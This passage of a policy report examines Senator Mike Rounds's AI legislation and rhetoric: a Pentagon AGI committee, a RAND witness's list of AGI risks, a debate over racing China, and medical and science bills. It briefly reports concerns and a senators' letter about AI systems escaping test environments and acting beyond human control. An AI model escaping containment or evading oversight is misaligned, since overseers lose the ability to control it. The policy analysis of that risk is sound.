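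Two of the five duties in Rounds's bill are about adversaries and two about military use. Guardrails appear once, as one of four parts of the adoption strategy. The bill does not mention an American system escaping control. The Pentagon could study that possibility as one of AGI's "implications", but the bill would not require it to.

The negotiators gave the Pentagon's own systems more attention. Their strategy had to consider how commanders would keep oversight when using AI and whether humans could override it "through technical, policy, or other operational controls". Basumallik and colleagues say the enacted section requires guardrails to maintain appropriate human decision-making and prevent misuse. The close match in leaders, dates and duties suggests that the law grew out of Rounds's bill. It is unclear who added the language on risk and override, so there isn't enough evidence to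 credit him with it.

Basumallik and colleagues found no public document, as of June 30, 2026, showing whether the Pentagon had set up the committee by the April deadline or whether it had met. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either step, so the committee may have been working without public notice. It must meet at least once every three months but has no staff or budget of its own, and its members could easily pass the work to subordinates. In March 2026, Republican Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a briefing on the plans within 60 days.

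Hegseth's priorities may affect how seriously the committee takes its new duties. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The report to Congress is due on January 31. Rounds will probably have lost his cybersecurity chair shortly before then, which would leave him with less power to call a hearing on the report.

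### A rival first, or AI out of control

The duties in S. 2604 suggest that Rounds speaks most about the danger of a rival getting AGI first, and noticeably less about AI escaping human control. His hearings and speeches mostly support that reading.

At a hearing of his cybersecurity subcommittee in March 2025, four months before he introduced the bill, Rounds cited DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model released that year. Unless the United States acted soon, he said, "China will not be playing catch up. We will." The transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), shows that he also heard a detailed case for worrying about more than China. Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND described five national security problems that AGI could create:

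- one country suddenly gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to strike back;
- the countries that adopt AGI best gain power over the rest;
- AGI teaches people without expertise to build dangerous weapons;
- AGI breaks out of its restrictions and acts beyond human control;
- the race to build AGI makes countries misread each other and start a conflict.

In his first question, Rounds told Mitre that "we can't slow down on the development of AI" because competitors would pull ahead. He acknowledged that "there can also be some dangers involved" and asked how the country could keep them in mind. Mitre advised the government to follow the technology closely, experiment with military uses, and plan for emergencies, including loss of control and a Chinese breakthrough. Rounds thanked him and turned to defense funding and unused military data. Jacky Rosen,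 the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked the witnesses how to design guardrails.

Later Rounds asked all three witnesses how much control humans should keep over weapons. He distinguished between a person making each decision, arming a system and then letting it respond, and taking no part. His example was a ship defending itself against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea with less than a minute to react. Mitre replied that the military might need kill switches and ways to cut off a model that was "breaking out of the box". Rounds, who was mainly interested in how quickly a weapon has to respond, did not pursue the point.

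Mitre also said the Pentagon was not doing enough to anticipate where AI would be in a few years. Rounds's bill would have given senior officials that job, and it follows Mitre's advice on studying rivals and looking for military uses. The bill does not address Mitre's warning about AI as an independent actor.

Rounds was most forceful about China in October 2025, at a lunch held by The Ripon Society, a Republican-leaning policy group. After describing Chinese work on quantum computers that could break American codes, he said, "We cannot lose this race." He then said the country had to win in AI too, "or else we're going to be speaking Chinese". He put China's power capacity at roughly 3,000 gigawatts, growing by more than 300 a year, and said America was not adding enough. A month earlier, *Senator calls for increased investments in AI tools to conduct cyber defense* (Beard, 2025) had quoted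 his goal to "rapidly accelerate" the Pentagon's use of AI cyber tools.

Some of this emphasis comes from the setting, since a senator who chairs a military subcommittee will naturally talk about rival powers at its hearings. Two of his later appearances add little. *Rounds Discusses AI with Witnesses at Senate Armed Services Committee Hearing* (2026), from the senator's office, names the energy secretary and the head of the nuclear weapons agency as the witnesses at a May 13 hearing but does not quote Rounds. His remarks at the Halifax International Security Forum on November 21, as reported in ABC News' *US senator says Pentagon restrictions on Canada focus on think tanks* (2026), concerned Pentagon restrictions on dealings with Canada and did not touch on AI.

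Evidence against the reading comes mainly from 2026. *Rounds Secures National Defense Victories*, from the senator's office, covers the Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027. It credits him with rules requiring human judgment over autonomous weapons and AI tools "when appropriate", and promises in the same sentence not to slow down soldiers or industry. The October letter with Cantwell goes further, because it opens with American models escaping their test environments. The senators sent it to the director of national intelligence, who chairs the White House task force on AI, and to the president's science adviser. They also warned that AI was becoming "dramatically more capable" at finding software flaws and operating on its own. Rounds may have become more worried about control after that year's incidents, though one joint letter is not enough to show it.

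### Does racing make loss of control more likely?

Critics of the race argue that the first danger makes the second worse. A country that believes the other is about to win has a reason to shorten its testing and release systems it does not fully understand. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned that the two countries risked driving humanity "off a cliff". Mitre's fifth problem includes the possibility that a government might attack first because it feared falling behind. An American victory would also be worth little if nobody could control the winning system.

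Rounds gave a partial answer when he told Mitre that slowing down would let competitors pass the United States, which is an argument against the United States stopping alone. Bourgon had already tried to answer that argument in 2023 by proposing a coalition of countries that would pledge not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe. Its members would restrict exports of advanced chips so that outsiders could not train such systems. Bourgon conceded that the plan would need an unusual degree of cooperation. It would also need a reliable way to detect cheating.

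Rounds does not seem to have responded publicly to a proposal of that kind. The closest he came was at the Ripon lunch, when someone asked about international collaboration on AI. He said he would like China to become a competitor instead of an adversary, but "it takes two people to agree on that, not just one". He also wanted to work closely with allies. His answer leaves room for an agreement if China were willing, but he did not say what he would ask of China or what limits on American developers he would accept in return.

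## Bills and hopes for medicine and science

At the South by Southwest festival in Austin in March 2025, Rounds said that, with the right investment and AI to speed up research, "we could probably cure cancer in the next five years" (Axios, *"AI is here to stay" and it can make lives better*). On a podcast at the same festival, he said "we can cure the vast majority of cancers that afflict mankind" over the same period (Washington AI Network, *Sen. Mike Rounds Predicts AI Could Cure Cancer in Five Years*, 2025). He does not seem to have explained what would count as a cure.

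The subject is personal for Rounds. His wife Jean died in November 2021 of a sarcoma, a kind of cancer that makes up about 1% of American cases and, he said, attracts little research. In an interview with Axios (2023), he said that tumors appeared in her brain that summer and he thought the end was very close. A radiation treatment using technology that had not existed two years earlier eliminated them in about a month and gave her another four months.

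### What the benefits have to do with regulation

Rounds treats these benefits as a second reason to develop AI quickly, alongside the race with China. In Austin he said AI was important "not just because of the defense of our country" but because it could improve the quality of life in America and elsewhere. He gave Axios the same reason in February 2024 for saying that AI was "not all scary stuff". In October 2023 he hosted a panel on AI and cancer. According to his prepared remarks in Dakota War College's *Rounds Hosts Discussion on AI in Cancer Research*, he wanted any new rules to be "speeding up AI innovation in this space, not slowing it down".

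The reasoning seems to be that if AI brings cures sooner, a rule that delays AI also delays the cures, and some patients die waiting. Rounds did not spell out those steps in these remarks. It is a serious argument because supporters of a licensing regime have to address the harm that caution could cause.

Some rules would slow medicine and science more than others. Requiring developers to check whether a chatbot can help someone build a weapon would hardly delay a program that reads X-rays, but licensing general-purpose models might delay tools that scientists use every day. At the Austin event, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which sponsored it, distinguished AI tools that extend what people can do from AGI, which he called "a competitor". If most of the medical benefit comes from the tools, Congress could restrict AGI without losing much of that benefit. Rounds has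 not said whether he thinks curing cancer requires AGI.

### Training AI on patient records

The cures Rounds hopes for depend on large shared datasets. Developers train a medical AI model on many examples, such as the genes in patients' tumors, the treatments they had and how long they lived, until it can predict the outcome for a new patient. Sharing matters most for rare diseases. Rounds puts sarcoma at 1% of cancers, so a hospital that treats 2,000 cancer patients a year would see about 20 with sarcoma, which is too few to learn much from, while a hundred such hospitals could pool the records of 2,000.

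Rounds told South Dakota legislators in August 2024 that "these huge databases have got to be accurate". *Federal health officials tout AI for medical research in South Dakota* (Hult, 2024) describes a model that Bill Harris, a professor at the University of South Dakota, is developing to look for patterns of fatty acids in blood samples. He hopes to predict Alzheimer's disease about four years sooner than doctors can now.

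Rounds also argues that such research costs little compared with illness. He told Axios in 2023 that the country would spend trillions of dollars over the coming decades caring for people with Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and that AI could delay both diseases for years. In May 2024 he defended the roadmap's $32 billion spending target partly by pointing to possible cures for some cancers and chronic illnesses, as DRG News reported. The comparison holds only if the research succeeds, because otherwise the country pays for the research on top of the care.

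His main attempt to build the datasets was the GUIDE AI Act, which he and Heinrich introduced in July 2024 in the same package as his financial sandbox bill. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4862* (2024) would make the National Library of Medicine the "central exchange center of federated data sharing". "Federated" usually means that hospitals and laboratories keep their own data and researchers reach it through a common system, so nobody has to copy everything into one place.

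The records would come from hospitals in Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. Starting a year after the bill became law, a hospital would have to ask every patient it admitted for permission to share their health data for research. If the patient agreed, the hospital would have to share the electronic record. The bill would authorize $660 million for fiscal 2025:

| Agency | Task | Amount |
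|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Computing, datasets, training and research | $400 million |
| National Coordinator for Health Information Technology | Use of electronic health records in research | $10 million |
| National Coordinator for Health Information Technology | Common standards, so that records from different hospitals fit together | $50 million |
| National Library of Medicine | The data exchange center | $100 million |
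| National Library of Medicine | A data science program | $100 million |

That is about 2% of the roadmap's yearly target, but it would have been a large increase for the field. The NIH spent $296 million on AI and machine learning in medical research in 2023, according to Hult. Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

### Privacy

Rounds told Axios in February 2024 that the AI Insight Forums had made him realize the importance of protecting individual privacy while giving AI sophisticated datasets to train on. The GUIDE AI Act would require a hospital to get a patient's consent before sharing any of their data under the bill. Rounds was also willing to put a new legal duty on private institutions because the duty would produce more data.

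Consent alone doesn't resolve every privacy concern, though. People entering a hospital are often ill or frightened and may sign whatever is put in front of them. The bill has no rule on removing names from records, who may see them or what happens when a patient withdraws permission. Existing health privacy law would cover some of this. Lyric Jorgenson, an NIH official who spoke to the same South Dakota committee as Rounds, listed more safeguards. She wanted researchers to remove identifying details and work with data in the cloud, where a manager can vet users and track who opens each file, which is much harder with a flash drive.

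Rounds told the committee that the United States was better placed to protect privacy than China, which collects data by watching its citizens. He asked, "Do you want AI to be developed in a place like that?" That is a reason to prefer American development, but it leaves open how an American database would protect patients' privacy.

The bill went to the Senate health committee. MeriTalk reported that Rounds tried to attach it to the 2025 defense bill. Rounds's bill did not pass, and ETO AGORA's *S.4862*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct. He was still promoting the idea in Austin in March 2025, but he does not appear to have introduced the bill again.

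### Making science ten times faster

On March 14, 2025, five days after the Axios event, Rounds and Heinrich announced the American Science Acceleration Project, according to RealClearPolicy's *America's Innovation Slowdown Is in Crisis* (2025). The aim is to make American science ten times faster by 2030. The Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)* compares it to building the interstate highways and divides the work into five parts:

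- data, including the world's largest collection of scientific data;
- computing power for researchers;
- AI, including "scientific copilots" that take over routine tasks;
- collaboration between disciplines;
- process, meaning faster regulation and testing, so that vaccines and treatments reach the market in weeks or months.

The project is joint, so its language is not necessarily Rounds's own. The section on AI describes the great opportunities expected from the "responsible development and use" of AGI. Better tools for scientists are easier to agree on than limits for developers, and the endorsers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as well as two groups that worry about AI's dangers, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

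The senators set the target before they had a way to measure progress toward it. In the American Science Acceleration Project's *ASAP Request for Information*, they asked the public to suggest, by June 30, 2025, ways to measure the speed of science. Their example of a measurable goal was cutting the time to bring a drug to market from ten years to one. They also asked how to balance privacy with open access to data, which suggests they did not think the GUIDE AI Act had settled the matter.

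The sociologist Alondra Nelson saw hope in the project while the Trump administration was cutting research. But in *Ten times faster is not 10 times better*, Nelson (2025) warned that speed alone would "exacerbate historical weaknesses in our innovation system". The senators had anticipated part of this objection by asking respondents how to bring breakthroughs to market without sacrificing safety or public trust, without proposing an answer themselves.

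### The Homestake AI Act

The project's first bill came sixteen months later. Rounds and Heinrich introduced the Homestake AI Act, S. 4991, on July 15, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Rounds sponsors bipartisan Homestake AI Act to speed cures for myriad diseases* (2026). The bill concerns organisms that live in extreme environments, so it avoids the problem of patient privacy.

The U.S. Senate's *Homestake AI Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Energy Department 180 days after the bill becomes law to choose at least five places with a broad range of extreme conditions. The department would consider places with great heat or pressure, places at risk of destruction before 2050, and places likely to hold organisms useful in treating cancer, diabetes or dementia. It could hire universities or companies to collect samples of animals, plants, fungi and microbes. Working with the Agriculture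 Department and the Smithsonian Institution, it would then sequence each organism's whole genome and record its metabolites, the small molecules its cells make and use.

The results would go into a database open to people in the United States. The department would have to keep the data from foreigners as far as practicable, but would also have to coordinate with scientific projects in allied countries. The bill does not specify how partners in countries such as Japan or Britain could help avoid duplicate work without seeing the data. The physical samples could never leave the country. The department would plan a storage site able to keep running through a catastrophe, and would have to consider whether the site could survive a meteor strike.

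One of the five places must be a mine deeper than 4,500 feet that contains an underground science facility. That fits the Sanford Underground Research Facility, in the old Homestake gold mine in Lead, South Dakota. *Rounds Introduces Legislation to Expedite Scientific Research on Diseases*, from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds, quotes the facility's director as saying the laboratory was excited to "potentially play a role". The rule has a scientific case because deep mines hold unusual microbes, but it also steers work to Rounds's state.

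To show how this could lead to treatments, Rounds cites the Gila monster, a desert lizard that can live on a few meals a year. A hormone in its venom slows digestion, and the hormone's discovery helped lead to the diabetes drug Ozempic. With the new database, a researcher could train a model on thousands of genomes and use it to look for genes that might produce a similar hormone. A laboratory would make the most promising molecules and test them on cells and animals. Any that worked would go into trials with patients.

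AI has already had one success of this kind. Josh New of SeedAI, a group that supports the bill, pointed to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and said it was possible only because researchers had spent decades building the data behind it. That history is a good argument for collecting data, but it gives little reason to expect quick cures. Developing a drug from the Gila monster's hormone was also slow. Scientists described the hormone in the early 1990s, and American regulators approved the first drug developed from it in 2005.

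The bill authorizes "such sums as are necessary" instead of a fixed budget. It requires the work to fit the goals of the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up research with AI. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to that program (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The U.S. Senate's record shows that the bill went to the Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, and there is no sign of a committee vote. Like the sandbox bill, it will lapse in early January unless Congress enacts it.

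### Testing the cancer claim

The five-year period in Rounds's claim ends in March 2030. Collection under the Homestake AI Act could have continued until July 2031, even if the bill had become law on the day he introduced it. The GUIDE AI Act was more relevant to his claim because it would have gathered records from cancer patients, but it is no longer before Congress. His claim also depended on "the right types of investments". The White House's senior science official said in July 2026 that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

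AI is already helping radiologists find breast cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it caught 73.8%, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could have been due to chance.

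This is strong evidence because random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups of women differed in some other way. It supports Rounds's broader point that AI can improve people's lives. However, it concerns detection, and finding a tumor earlier may make treatment easier but does not cure it.

The other result, about research itself, comes from *AI in Science*, for which Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Someone who works 40 hours a week would finish the same work in 33, or about 1.2 times as fast. Working ten times as fast would mean finishing in four hours. The scientists estimated their own savings, and Google, which sells AI, helped run the study, so the true figure could well be lower. A survey of time saved would also miss a discovery that nobody could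 have made without AI.

About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. This is a particular problem for cancer. For a drug that takes three years to find and seven to test, patients would still wait seven years if AI found it in an afternoon.

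Rounds and Heinrich want to shorten drug testing, and the last part of their science project is about doing so. But neither the GUIDE AI Act nor the Homestake AI Act would change how the government tests or approves drugs. AI may well help produce important cancer treatments by 2030. Curing most cancers by then would require much faster testing as well as better ideas, and Rounds has not proposed a bill that would speed up testing that much.

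### The South Dakota Mines event

Rounds again argued for investment on October 2, 2026, at South Dakota Mines, an engineering university in Rapid City. He appeared with Anthony Cimino and Dylan Shields of Anthropic at a public discussion announced in KOTA Radio's *South Dakota Mines to Host AI Forum Featuring Senator Mike Rounds* (2026). Shields, an engineer, showed how AI writes software and helps with research. The audience asked about privacy, accountability and the safety of increasingly powerful systems, and the Anthropic speakers said human oversight remained essential.

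KOTA Radio's *AI Experts and Senator Rounds Highlight Opportunities, Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) paraphrased Rounds as calling for continued investment and saying AI could speed up innovation in fields from medicine to manufacturing. He also stressed keeping the public's trust and making sure students still learn to think critically as AI spreads through schools and workplaces. Trust matters to his plans for medicine because patients who distrust AI can refuse to share their records. Later that month, he and Cantwell sent the White House their letter on AI incidents, some of which involved Anthropic's models.
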